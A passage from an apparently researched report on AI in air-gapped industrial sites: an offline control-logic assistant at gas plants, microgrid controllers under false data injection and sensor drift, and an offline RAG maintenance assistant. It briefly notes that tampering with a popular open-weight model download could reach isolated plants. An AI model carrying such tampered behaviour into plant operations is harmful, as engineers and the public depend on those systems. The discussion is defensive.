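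Langner doubts that later attackers would need a state's resources. He estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went toward hiding the attack, which attackers who want publicity could skip. Power stations and chemical plants also use standard equipment from a few manufacturers, so attackers could reuse their work at many sites. He considers air gaps useful but not sufficient. ESET's Alexis Dorais-Joncas says they give extra protection but are "not a silver bullet".

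Later events have so far supported the defenders more than Langner on sabotage. GoldenJackal, APT37 and Velvet Ant were all spying, while the attackers who disrupted American water utilities in 2026 chose controllers on the open internet. An air gap probably keeps out most people who would attack a small waterworks today. This is partly because easier targets are available, so the protection would weaken if most utilities disconnected their controllers.

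The defenders' argument also covers only attackers who choose a particular plant. By September 2010, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, though its creators wanted to damage very few of them. Ordinary criminals also use USB sticks. Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) reports the return of a worm whose servers police had seized in 2019. Malware that has to download its next component would be unable to do so on an isolated network, but a program that arrives complete could still erase or encrypt files there.

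Langner's point about standard equipment also applies to isolated AI. Many sites can run the same open-weight model on the same inference server, so an attacker who tampered with a popular download could reach isolated plants without knowing anything about them.

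## An offline assistant at two gas power plants

*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a language-model assistant that helps engineers at two gas power plants find out why a turbine shut itself down. This work requires detailed knowledge of the plant's control program, similar to what the people who wrote Stuxnet needed to sabotage Natanz. Fu and Gabriel work for GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and their control systems. Their paper helps in judging the claim that isolated AI is easier to audit, because it compares the assistant now in use with two earlier designs that the developers abandoned.

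### From the control program to an answer

A trip is an automatic emergency shutdown. The turbine's controllers monitor signals such as speed, temperature and valve position, and combine them in small units of logic called blocks. When the signals meet certain conditions, a block switches on a protection signal and the turbine stops. To explain a trip, an engineer starts from that protection signal and works backwards through the blocks that feed it. This can be slow because the printed control logic the developers worked with runs to 6,979 pages.

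The assistant does the tracing in five steps:

1. An engineer exports the control logic as structured data from the software that engineers use to write the control program.
2. A program turns the export into a graph, a database that stores blocks and signals as nodes and records which feeds which. At one plant the graph has 221,406 nodes from seven controllers. Each graph has a version. After a change to the control logic, the assistant gets a new export and a complete new graph, so it never mixes old logic with new.
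3. The assistant sorts the engineer's question into one of eight types, such as which block produces a signal, what lies upstream of it, or how two nodes connect. The language model helps with the sorting only as a fallback. The assistant can decline a question that fits no type, and it asks for clarification if a short name matches several components.
4. Fixed search code for that type runs on the graph. The language model has no part in planning the search.
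5. A language model on the same server explains the result in plain English, under instructions to use only the retrieved evidence. The engineer can also open the retrieved connections as an interactive diagram and compare the explanation with it.

RAG typically fetches passages that resemble the question, while this search follows exact connections from one named signal to the next.

The graph, the application and the model run on a single server at the plant. The server reads alarms from the distributed control system (the network of controllers that runs the plant) and past readings from the historian. It cannot write to the control system or operate anything, so it can only advise.

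This partly satisfies Vaughan, though he would also put the model behind a one-way link. Fu and Gabriel describe the read-only access as a configuration, so it may depend on software settings. A data diode between the control system and the server would give firmer protection. Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations* advertises a similar assistant with local models. Emerson builds its assistant directly into the control system, so a buyer has even more reason to ask what the model can write to.

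### Reading the control logic from a PDF

The first prototype started from PDF printouts of control logic, which engineers routinely send one another. The developers gave a vision language model, which reads pictures as well as text, an image of each page and asked it to list the blocks, signals, connections and equations. Qwen 3.5-397B, an open-weight model, read all 6,979 pages in 3.1 hours on four H200 graphics processors, for an estimated $124.

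Only about half of the connections the model reported existed in the control logic (a precision of 0.51). It recognised blocks well (0.97) but signals badly (0.33), sometimes because it copied a label from the drawing instead of the signal's internal name. It also left the "not" sign out of some equations. That reverses a condition, so a trip that requires a signal to be off would appear to require it to be on. Nobody knows how many real connections the model missed, because the developers could not fully match the export to individual pages.

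A short trial would have overstated Qwen's accuracy on equations, which was 75 percent on a sample of 100 pages but only 36 percent on the whole document. On the same sample, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 4 percent of the equations right, and its connection precision was 0.24, compared with 0.41 for Qwen.

The developers then consulted controls engineers, who told them that the software that produced the printouts could export the same logic directly. Newer vision models may read such pages better, but they would still have to reconstruct logic that the plant already has in exact form. Fu and Gabriel conclude that a team should look for the original source of its data before choosing a model. They would use vision models only for information that no structured source contains, which could well matter at older plants with paper drawings.

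If the developers had kept the PDF reader, the plant's record would have been entirely local, but about half of its connections would have been false. An auditor could have traced an answer back to that record and still identified the wrong cause.

### Letting the model plan the search

The second prototype used the correct graph but left the search to a tool-calling agent, a language model that chooses a search tool, reads the result and decides whether to search again or answer. The developers compared the agent with the fixed plans on 40 questions, running each three times. Both designs used the same graph and the same smaller model, Qwen 3.5-35B, on the same kind of local machine.

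| Measure | Agent plans the search | Fixed plans |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness score, as judged by a language model | 85% | 94% |
| Median time to answer | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Average text processed per question, in tokens (word fragments) | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Average database queries per question | 9.1 | 2.0 |
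| Overlap of retrieved nodes between runs | 0.61 | 1.0 |

For an audit, the overlap matters most. It is the number of nodes that both runs retrieved, divided by the number that at least one of them retrieved. Fixed plans always retrieved the same nodes for the same question. With the agent, on average, roughly four in ten of the nodes appeared in only one of the two runs, so an examiner who repeated a question months later might see different evidence than the engineer did. The agent made between 0 and 31 database calls per question. When it made none, it answered without evidence from the graph, and an examiner would have nothing to check the answer against.

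Evidence can overlap perfectly and still be wrong, since a mistake in the fixed code would recur every time. But a recurring mistake is much easier to find and correct than an intermittent one.

The correctness scores deserve less weight. The developers generated the questions from eight templates covering the eight supported types, all using the part of the graph around a single alarm. This favours the fixed plans, because no question fell outside their range. A language model then graded the answers against reference answers also generated by software. Fu and Gabriel call the result a comparative measure for development, not an independently validated estimate of accuracy in the field. The overlap figure doesn't depend on a model's grading, and it is what one would expect from running the same code on the same graph.

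The weaker part of the deployed design is sorting questions by type. Questions made from templates are easy to sort, but an engineer in the middle of an incident may phrase one in a way that gets it sorted under the wrong type. The search would still be repeatable, but it would answer a different question. Fixed plans also don't suit every task, and Fu and Gabriel would still use an agent where nobody can list the necessary operations in advance.

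### The valve trip of October 2025

The developers tested the assistant by replaying a real trip from October 2025 at a unit where the assistant is now in use. The trip involved a compressor bleed valve, which lets air out of the turbine's compressor. On some turbine models, these valves release air during start-up and shutdown, according to Combined Cycle Journal's *Are your compressor bleed valves open or closed?* GE's *Stainless steel compressor bleed valves*, a page advertising a replacement, lists their failure among the common causes of trips.

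The protection signal, `L86CBPS_F_A`, indicates that the valve is not where the controller told it to go. When a user asked what produces this signal, the assistant traced it back through two blocks that pass the signal along to a third block that computes it:

`(A+D)*~B*C`

Here `+` means "or", `*` means "and", and `~` means "not". The signal comes on if A or D is true, B is false and C is true. A is true when the valve's commanded and measured positions differ too much. D is the block's own output, fed back as an input, so once A has switched the signal on, D keeps it on even if the valve then moves, until B or C changes. B and C come from two other signals, L14HS and L14HT.

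The graph shows only which conditions can cause the trip, so a separate analysis tool read the historian's stored values to find out which of them did. The commanded position had fallen from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97. Fu and Gabriel take this as confirmation that the valve did not move before the trip. A stuck position sensor could produce the same readings, so someone would still have to inspect the valve. But the two steps narrow thousands of pages of logic to one component, and another engineer can repeat both.

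The model's written explanation of this trace is less trustworthy than the trace. The explanation calls L14HT a "high-temperature condition" and describes signals such as TNK14HR1 as tank level and pressure indicators. On GE turbines these names probably refer to speed. In *When Will 88CR start?*, an engineers' forum thread about another GE turbine, Neo lists L14HT as a "Cooldown slow roll start speed relay", and an experienced contributor replies as though TNK14HR1 were a speed setting. Combined Cycle Journal's *Troubleshooting Speedtronic Mark I and II control systems* identifies four similar signals, including 14HS, as speed relays. A second forum thread, *Getting a better understanding of gas turbine control*, gives the 14HS threshold as usually 95 percent speed.

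Signal names vary between plants, and the contributor who answered Neo warns that even the official descriptions can be "downright wrong". Still, the expression makes good sense if both signals measure speed. The protection signal could then come on only when the turbine had passed a low speed but not reached operating speed, which fits valves that operate during start-up and shutdown. An engineer who trusted the model's summary could reasonably look for a heat problem instead.

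If the wording is wrong, the mistake arose in the last step, after the search had found the right signals. The model seems to have guessed what the abbreviations stood for. An automatic judge could easily miss such an error. The benchmark's judge compared each answer with the graph and a reference text, looking for contradictions, missing elements, wrong directions and irrelevant details. If neither defined L14HT, a wrong meaning would not show up as a contradiction. It would be safer for the fixed code to fetch each signal's description from a list checked by the plant's engineers, so that the model doesn't have to guess.

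### Where the audit trail comes from

An examiner investigating the October trip could run the same search on that day's version of the control logic and get the same nodes. The search is repeatable because the data came directly from the engineering software, each graph has a version, and fixed code searches it. None of this depends on isolation, since GE Vernova could run the export, graph and search code in a distant data centre and retrieve the same nodes. The agent in the benchmark also ran on local hardware, with the same model and data, and its evidence still changed from run to run.

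A connected version would even cope fairly well when cloud providers change their models without notice. A new model might word its explanations differently and sort a few questions differently, but the fixed code would search the same way.

Isolation kept the plants' data on site. Site policies forbid data from leaving either plant, which ruled out cloud-hosted models. *Testing Fine Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis* (2026) recommends local, offline models for the power grid because leaked grid data could put the public at risk. However, neither the plants' policies nor the suppliers' promises that data stays on site require a full air gap.

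Working offline probably encouraged the better design indirectly. A plant's own server has limited capacity, which makes it hard to run an agent that sometimes needs nearly two minutes to answer. Fu and Gabriel say that taking planning away from the model made the single server practical. A team with plenty of cloud capacity might have kept the agent and put up with its inconsistency.

Siemens Energy, a competitor, puts more emphasis on connection. *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026) summarises the view of the company's Mark Robens that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operational data. The GE Vernova assistant has connected operational data without an outside link, because the live alarms and historian it needs are both inside the plant.

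Even an exact export may not contain every cause of a trip. In another forum thread, *Gas Turbine control*, a contributor explains that the Mark VI, an older GE control system, has separate protection processors whose code engineers cannot view in the usual software. These processors can stop the turbine when it overspeeds, when someone presses an emergency stop button or when one of seven hard-wired inputs opens. The contributor believes that some engineers copy those inputs into the visible program just so these trips show up there. Some turbines also have a mechanical device that trips them through the oil system. The two plants in the paper may use newer equipment, so the thread does not establish that their exports have this gap. But an operator should check which protections the export leaves out before treating the graph as complete.

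The export is also only as trustworthy as the computer that produces it. If malware like Stuxnet infected that computer, the export could omit the attackers' changes. The graph would still be versioned, repeatable and faithful to the export, but it would describe a different program from the one the controllers were running.

An outside examiner would also need the owners' permission to repeat the search, because the control logic and the assistant's code are proprietary and GE Vernova cannot release them. The same obstacle would arise with a cloud service.

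### The missing results from the control room

Engineers at both plants use the assistant to investigate alarms and trips, but nobody has published evidence that they find causes faster or that the plants run more reliably. Site policies prevent the installations from sending usage telemetry to a central service, so Fu and Gabriel report only technical measurements and their experience of the deployment, not whether operators' response times or plant availability changed.

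The evidence of practical benefit is thus a single replay of a past event. Engineers at GE Vernova reported it, using their own company's product and one manufacturer's control format. A replay can show that the assistant finds the relevant logic, but not whether an engineer under pressure would have asked the right question or would have found the stuck valve just as quickly without help.

The policies also deprive the developers of routine feedback. With telemetry from many sites, a supplier could see which questions the assistant declines and which explanations engineers correct. If L14HT does refer to speed, one correction could improve the assistant at every site. Instead, engineers at each plant have to notice the error themselves and find an approved way to report it.

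Some of this loss is avoidable. Fu and Gabriel plan to develop performance measures that the plant can collect locally without exposing sensitive data. A plant could start more simply by recording how long engineers take to confirm the cause of each trip, with and without the assistant. If the site's policy permitted it, someone could take a page of totals off site.

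## A microgrid controller without outside data

The assistant at the two gas plants can only advise engineers, but a microgrid controller switches equipment itself. A microgrid is a small local grid with its own generators, batteries and customers, for instance in a remote village or on a military base. Some microgrids connect to the main grid and can separate from it, which engineers call islanding. Others have no main grid to connect to. An islanded microgrid can lose power because of a bad forecast or a faulty sensor, even without an attack.

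### The control loop

A typical controller repeats four steps:

1. It measures the load, the solar output and the battery's state of charge (the percentage of its capacity that is left).
2. It forecasts load and sunshine for the next few hours.
3. It plans when to charge or discharge the battery and when to run a generator.
4. It dispatches the plan by sending power settings to the equipment.

Repetition matters because forecasts are always somewhat wrong. *Multiobjective optimization-based design and dispatch of islanded, hybrid microgrids* (2026) explains that new measurements let a controller correct for forecast errors. The controller can't do this reliably if the measurements are wrong.

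Forecasting and planning happen at the slowest of three levels of control. *A Connectively Stable and Robust DAPI Control Scheme for Islanded Networks* (2025) gives the usual time scales. Primary control stabilises voltage and frequency within seconds, secondary control returns them to their target values within seconds to minutes, and tertiary control manages energy over minutes to hours. Primary control usually relies on droop, a rule by which each power converter adjusts its output based on local measurements. Protection devices such as circuit breakers sit beneath all three levels and disconnect equipment when it exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the model has planned.

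### When outside inputs stop

| Outside input | What the controller uses it for | What it can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | Predicting solar and wind output, and demand for heating or cooling | Predict from past readings on site |
| Electricity prices | Deciding when to buy, sell or store electricity | Use a fixed tariff, or ignore prices while islanded |
| Retraining by the supplier | Adapting the model to new equipment and habits | Keep the old model, or retrain it on site |

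How much the controller loses depends on how its forecasts are made. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, describes a controller that receives 7.5 hours of demand and wind forecasts. The demand forecast combines temperatures with consumption on the previous day and in the previous week, so most of its data would still be available after a disconnection. The wind forecast starts from weather data, so a disconnection would affect it more.

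Some designs use no weather data. *On-Meter Graph Machine Learning* (2026) predicts solar output in a village microgrid with no cloud connection, using only past power readings. An isolated site can also retrain its model locally. *On-Device Training of PV Power Forecasting Models in a Smart Meter* (2025) trained a forecasting model on a mass-produced electricity meter with less than a gigabyte of memory. One risk of local retraining is that a model retrained on readings from a faulty sensor learns the sensor's errors.

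Forecast errors also do more harm when a microgrid is islanded, because it has no grid connection to make up for them. *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a larger grid connection could make up for many forecast errors, but with the connection reduced to 18 kW, the same kind of error led directly to load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers or equipment. An islanded microgrid's controller should therefore at least check the date on each forecast and stop using old ones.

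### Falsified measurements in a simulated microgrid

In *Robust data-driven NLMPC for real-time microgrid management under uncertainties*, Yaghoubi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2026) tested a learned controller against false data injection, in which an attacker alters the measurements a controller receives. They started from nonlinear model predictive control. This type of controller predicts how the microgrid would respond to different commands, picks the best sequence, and carries out only the first command before starting again with new measurements.

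The researchers made the predictions with a Bayesian neural network, which also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. When measurements look abnormal, the controller gives them less weight in its decisions. They trained the network on 100,000 simulated samples, 20 percent of which contained data altered by ±15 percent. The network stops learning once it is in use.

The simulated microgrid had solar panels, a diesel generator, a battery and a connection to the main grid. The new controller detected false data within 0.1 seconds and restored stability within 0.4 seconds. Compared with ordinary nonlinear predictive control, it reduced frequency deviations by 99.7 percent and fluctuations in active power, the part that does useful work, by 85 percent.

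These results come entirely from simulation, and an operator should not expect the same numbers on an island, where no main grid helps hold the frequency. The training samples were also 864 seconds apart, while the controller acts every 0.01 seconds. The researchers filled the gaps by interpolation, which can't recover fast changes that nobody recorded. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026), in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, warn more generally that simulations never perfectly match reality. The lack of hardware tests is common in this field. According to Kabalan (2026), most advanced proposals for sharing power in grid-connected microgrids have not gone beyond simulation or the laboratory.

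An air gap would keep out an intruder who comes in over the internet, as the attackers of the Polish wind and solar farms did. But a broken sensor can also produce false measurements, and *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) describes learned voltage controllers as highly vulnerable to both measurement errors and attacks. A detection time of 0.1 seconds is meaningful only for a fault with a clear beginning, and many sensor faults grow over weeks.

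### A battery that is emptier than its reading

A hypothetical microgrid has a 1,000 kWh battery that must supply a 50 kW critical load through a ten-hour night. At dusk the charge estimator reads 60 percent, but the true charge is 45 percent.

| | Charge | Energy left | Time at 50 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model uses | 60% | 600 kWh | 12 hours |
| What the battery holds | 45% | 450 kWh | 9 hours |

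The model predicts that the battery will last 12 hours, two more than needed, but the power fails an hour before the night ends. If the model used the apparent surplus to run an extra 10 kW of optional load, the power would fail even sooner. The predicted battery life would be exactly ten hours, but the battery would last only seven and a half.

Such an error can build up from a small fault. Many estimators add up the energy flowing in and out of a battery since its last known level. If the meter is off by half a kilowatt, the estimate will be off by 150 kWh, or 15 percentage points, after 300 hours unless someone recalibrates the meter.

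Repeating the control loop doesn't help either. When the battery is discharging at 50 kW, both the reading and the true charge fall by five percentage points an hour, so the gap stays the same and the estimator still reads 15 percent when the battery is empty.

No network attack is involved, so an air gap makes no difference. The model's arithmetic is right, and an examiner who had only the log would find a reasonable plan but no explanation for the blackout.

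### How a site can detect drift by itself

The faulty estimator and a drifting model both cause a growing difference between what the controller predicts and what happens. A site can monitor this difference without an outside connection, but each method of doing so misses something.

In a holdout check, staff compare the model's predictions with recent readings kept out of its training data. This can show that a load forecast has become worse since customers bought air conditioners. It would not reveal the battery error if the readings came from the same faulty meter. The most accurate forecast also does not always lead to the best decisions. In *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, a model trained to reduce operating costs predicted load with an average error of 2.10 kW, compared with 1.95 kW for a model trained for accuracy.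 It was also worse at predicting solar output, but with the 18 kW connection it saved about 875 euros over the test period. A site should therefore track costs and hours of lost supply as well as forecast errors.

A second sensor is more useful for the battery, provided it doesn't share the first one's fault. Staff can also check the estimate independently by fully charging the battery. In the example, the battery would take 550 kWh to fill, while the estimator would lead staff to expect 400 kWh. But a microgrid may go weeks in winter without enough sunshine to fill its battery.

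Staff can also compare readings with a physical model. Generation and battery discharge together must equal the load plus losses, so if the readings don't add up, at least one meter is wrong. This works well for large faults, but staff could easily mistake an error of half a kilowatt in 50, or 1 percent, for ordinary inaccuracy.

Controllers can do some of this automatically. *Communication-free fault-tolerant control of distributed DC microgrid against sensor faults* tested a scheme on six simulated generating units that did not need to exchange messages. The sensor faults included constant errors, steadily growing errors and complete failure.

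### What comparison with other sites adds

Suppose a site's solar output falls 8 percent below the model's prediction. The cause could be dust, ageing panels, a bad sensor or an unusually cloudy month. A supplier with data from a hundred similar sites could check whether the same fall appears at neighbouring sites, which would suggest weather, or at every site with the same software, which would suggest a software fault. An isolated site has only its own history, and a fault present from the start will look normal in it.

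Sharing data can also spread errors, however. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (Peivand and Nosratabadi, 2026) simulates four connected microgrids whose controllers learn together. False data at one site can affect the others through this shared learning, so the design discards extreme contributions and penalises sites that cause false alarms. An isolated site avoids this problem, and its staff can still get part of the benefit of comparison by carrying in summary figures from similar sites and checking them against their own.

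### Limits that do not depend on the learned model

A shield is fixed code that checks each command from a learned model and replaces unsafe ones. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, argues that such a check should work regardless of the model's quality or training data.

Nekoei and colleagues built a shield that checks commands for a simulated village microgrid with a wind turbine, a 672 kWh battery and two fuel generators. A generator that is warming up or cooling down can leave the microgrid short of power for up to eight minutes, so the shield simulates the next nine minutes twice before accepting a command. The first simulation assumes the worst case, in which demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates on record while the battery discharges at full power, but it lets the equipment use its emergency reserves.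 The second holds demand and wind constant and doesn't allow use of the reserves. If either simulation ends in a shortage, the shield substitutes the closest command that avoids one.

The shield uses no forecasts, so losing the weather data would not weaken it. The learned model above it does use them, and the microgrid would probably burn more fuel without them. In tests on 100 days of real demand and wind data, the shielded model broke no operating limit and used 24 percent less fuel than a control policy now in industrial use, with similar battery wear.

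But the researchers assume that the shield receives an exact battery reading, which they consider realistic with precise sensors. If the reading came from the estimator in the example, the shield would overestimate the available energy. The researchers suggest adding safety margins when models of the equipment are imperfect.

In the example, the night requires 500 kWh, or 50 percent of the battery. If tests show that the estimator can be wrong by up to 15 points, the fixed rule should add that margin and require a reading of at least 65 percent at dusk. A reading of 60 percent would then trigger action while there was still time. Operators could start a generator if they had one, or shed 5 kW of the least important load, since the battery would hold at least 450 kWh, enough for ten hours at 45 kW. Losing a tenth of the load all night is usually better than losing all of it for the last hour.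 *Readiness-Constrained Pre-Islanding Dispatch for Military Microgrids* (2026) applies similar reasoning to forecasts, and calculates the smallest battery reserve that can sustain a military microgrid under every forecast error it allows for.

Load shedding needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the estimator. If it waits for the estimator to show 10 percent, the battery in the example will be empty before any load is shed. A separate voltage relay or a fixed timetable would still work.

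Another approach is to let the learned model choose only from control settings that engineers have already checked for stability, as the neural network does in *D- ANN assisted decentralized frequency restoration schemes in Islanded AC microgrids*. The researchers tested this on real-time hardware connected to a simulated grid, which is stronger evidence than simulation alone but weaker than a test on a working microgrid.

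### Returning to conventional control

Operators also need a way to switch the learned model off. Nekoei and colleagues require the generators to start and stop in a fixed order so that the older rule-based system can take over at any time. Other sites can easily build the same fallback into their designs.

Conventional control is less efficient. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (2026) compared control methods in simulations, and a rule-based controller that kept the battery about half full in case of an outage had the highest operating costs. Those costs are reasonable for a temporary fallback.

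*On Theoretical Stability Proof and Stability Margin Analysis of Enhanced Droop-Free Control* (2026) points out that droop control is also sensitive to measurement errors. If the learned model and its replacement rely on the same faulty estimator, switching between them won't solve the problem.

Staff should rehearse the switch before they need it. *CityLearn v3* (2026), a simulator for local energy systems, can make a measurement disappear or stick at an old value without changing the underlying load. It can separately block commands or disable a battery. It records both the command the controller requested and the one the equipment carried out, which would also be useful in a real plant's log. A simulation can't show whether a real breaker opens, so a site also has to test its equipment. NLR, a US national laboratory, helped develop IEEE 2030.8, a standard for testing microgrid controllers,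 according to its page *Microgrid Controls*.

### The case for local control

A local controller keeps working when a storm brings down the phone line, which is often when people need the microgrid most. The points above are therefore not a reason to control a microgrid from a distant data centre.

Communication delays can disrupt a microgrid more than the loss of some links. In *Distributed Cooperative Control of BESSs in AC and DC Hybrid Microgrid* (2026), a simulation of conventional battery control, the failure of some communication links had little effect. A delay of 500 milliseconds caused small oscillations, and a delay of 1,000 milliseconds made the voltage unstable. Fast control should therefore not depend on a remote server, even when the connection is working.

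*Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) compared learned voltage controllers with no, partial and full communication, using data from a microgrid at the University of California, San Diego. Controllers that used only local measurements remained stable, and performance improved steadily as communication increased. This supports designing a controller that uses communication to improve performance but can keep the microgrid stable without it.

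Such a design doesn't require an air gap. A microgrid can run its controller on site and receive weather forecasts through an inward data diode, which would put it at C3 on Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's scale. Someone could still send it a false forecast, but a shield that doesn't use forecasts would limit the harm. The supplier could compare the battery with those at other sites only if data also left the site, through a separate outward link or on a drive that someone carries out.

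## A disconnected maintenance assistant and its signed updates

A technician repairing a pump works from manuals, unlike a microgrid controller, which works from measurements. Suppose a technician at a pumping station with no phone signal asks an AI assistant on a local computer what pressure a relief valve should open at. She can't look the figure up online, call the manufacturer or ask another model. If the assistant gives her the wrong pressure, she may well set the valve to it.

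The assistant therefore has to find the right page and refuse to answer if there isn't one. The page must also be correct, which depends on who prepared the last update and how it reached the site.

### From question to answer

Assistants of this kind usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which works as follows:

1. Before the assistant goes into service, software splits the manuals into short passages.
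2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. When the technician asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector.
4. The software finds the passages whose vectors point most nearly the same way as the question's. It scores them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
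5. The software puts the best few passages into the language model's prompt, with an instruction to answer only from them.
6. The model writes an answer and cites the passage it used.

The manuals stay outside the model's parameters, so an operator can correct a page without retraining the model. This suits isolated sites, since documents are easy to carry in. But the search selects passages by subject, so a passage it finds may lack the answer or give a false one.

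### The Raspberry Pi experiment

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, who proposed the C0 to C4 scale of isolation, tested an assistant like this on a small, cheap computer, a Raspberry Pi 5 with 16 GB of memory. They ran everything on its ordinary processor and compared three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (1.5B, 3B and 7B), each compressed to fit.

The document store held 950 passages from Wikipedia articles in SQuAD 2.0, a public collection of reading questions. The researchers asked 300 questions, 100 of each of these types:

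- Answerable questions have their answer in one of the passages. For the technician, this would be a valve pressure that the manual gives.
- Unanswerable questions concern a passage in the store that does not contain the answer. The technician's equivalent would be the pressure for a version of the valve that the manual doesn't cover.
- Out-of-corpus questions concern seven articles that the researchers had left out, much as if the technician asked about a crane whose manual nobody had loaded.

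Wikipedia articles are continuous prose, while manuals are full of tables, part numbers and diagrams, so the scores could be quite different at a real plant. The researchers simulated isolation in software by running the assistant in a part of the operating system without network access. That shows the assistant works offline, but it doesn't test defences against infected USB sticks or insiders. Both researchers work for securagen.ai, which develops commercial software in this field. They have published their code and data, so others can at least repeat the tests.

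### Accuracy and waiting time

The researchers scored answers in two ways. The lenient measure accepts any answer that contains the reference answer. The strict measure also penalises surplus words. It requires an F1 score of at least 0.5, where F1 = 2PR / (P + R), P is the share of the answer's words that match the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "6 bar" and the model gives it in a 12-word sentence, P is 2/12, R is 1, and F1 is about 0.29, so the answer fails the strict measure.

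| Model and passages in the prompt | Correct, lenient | Correct, strict | Median time per question | Unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, three passages | 27% | 17% | 10 s | 47% |
| 3B, one passage | 45% | 19% | 8 s | 80% |
| 3B, three passages | 75% | 31% | 22 s | 66% |
| 3B, five passages | 52% | 20% | 36 s | 68% |
| 7B, three passages | 75% | 74% | 50 s | 71% |

With three passages, the 3B and 7B models both scored 75 percent on the lenient measure, but the 3B model did far worse on the strict one because it was wordier. Its median answer was 12 tokens, compared with two for the 7B model. A technician could find the right pressure in a long answer, but the lenient measure would ignore any wrong statement in the same answer. The models also disagreed on 32 of the 100 answerable questions, with each right on 16 of them, so an operator can't treat them as interchangeable.

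The search placed the right passage among the top three for 98 percent of answerable questions, so most failures came from the language model. Giving the 3B model five passages didn't raise that rate, and correct answers fell to 52 percent. The extra passages probably distracted the model, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

Most of the waiting time went on processing the prompt. In a follow-up funded by their company, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, shortened the prompt by keeping only the three best sentences from the retrieved passages. The time per answer fell from 25.1 to 8.6 seconds, but the share of correct answers fell from 75 to 44 percent, even though 96 percent of the shortened prompts still contained the answer. Most of the failures were refusals, which are less dangerous than wrong answers, but a technician who gets too many will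 stop using the assistant.

The smallest model, at 1.5B, had a different fault, returning only a citation marker for 30 percent of all questions. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added a rule that counts these blank replies as refusals, which lowered the error rate among questions counted as answered from 81 percent to 46 percent. The rule discarded no correct answers, but it only relabels blank replies and does not correct false statements.

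With the same rule, the 7B model answered 105 of the 300 questions, 30 of them incorrectly. Two-thirds of the test questions had no answer in the store, so a technician who asks mostly about things her manuals cover should see a lower error rate.

### Questions the assistant should refuse

The researchers also tried a gate that blocks an answer when the best passage's similarity score is below a threshold. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the scores separate answerable questions from those the assistant should refuse. The AUROC is the probability that a random answerable question scores higher than a random question that should be refused. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

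The AUROC was 0.97 for out-of-corpus questions but only 0.68 for unanswerable ones. Unanswerable questions scored nearly as high on average (0.56) as answerable ones (0.60), while out-of-corpus questions averaged 0.44. The researchers set the threshold at about 0.50 to let through roughly 90 percent of answerable questions. On questions they had not used to set it, the gate blocked 88 percent of the out-of-corpus questions but only 28 percent of the unanswerable ones.

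At the pumping station, the gate would probably stop the question about the crane. It would probably pass the one about the missing version of the valve, because the manual covers a very similar valve. That mistake is more dangerous because the answer looks well sourced. Of the 7B model's 23 answers to unanswerable questions, 22 matched wording in a retrieved passage. A technician who checked the citation would find the pressure on the page, but it would be for another valve. A few of the 22 answers may have been right, since the researchers did not check whether other passages in the store answered those questions.

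Even without a gate, the models refused 91 to 99 percent of out-of-corpus questions. With the gate and the rule for blank replies, the 7B model refused 84 percent of unanswerable questions, though the gate reduced its correct answers by seven percentage points. The 1.5B model refused 89 percent but answered only 24 percent of the answerable questions correctly.

A threshold that works for one set of documents may not work for another. The Feretzakis and Papaspyridis follow-up compared three ways of scoring whether a question was answerable. A score from a question-answering model was the best on SQuAD (AUROC 0.86) but the worst on a set of web-search questions (0.70), probably because the model was trained on SQuAD. An operator therefore has to set the threshold using questions about its own manuals. For an isolated site, the publisher can do this in advance and send the threshold with the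 documents.

### What limited hardware costs

The Raspberry Pi experiment did not include a cloud model, so it can't show how much accuracy a site loses by going offline. It does show what a site gives up by choosing a model small enough for a weak computer. A power plant can afford better equipment than a Raspberry Pi, and the assistant at the two gas plants ran on a proper server, but a field crew that carries its assistant in a van has less choice of hardware.

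Even a site with a large server is limited to open-weight models. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the true gap is almost twice as long as public benchmarks show.

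The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photos of partly assembled furniture. This test is closer to maintenance work than most benchmarks are, since a technician may well want to photograph a half-assembled pump and ask what comes next.

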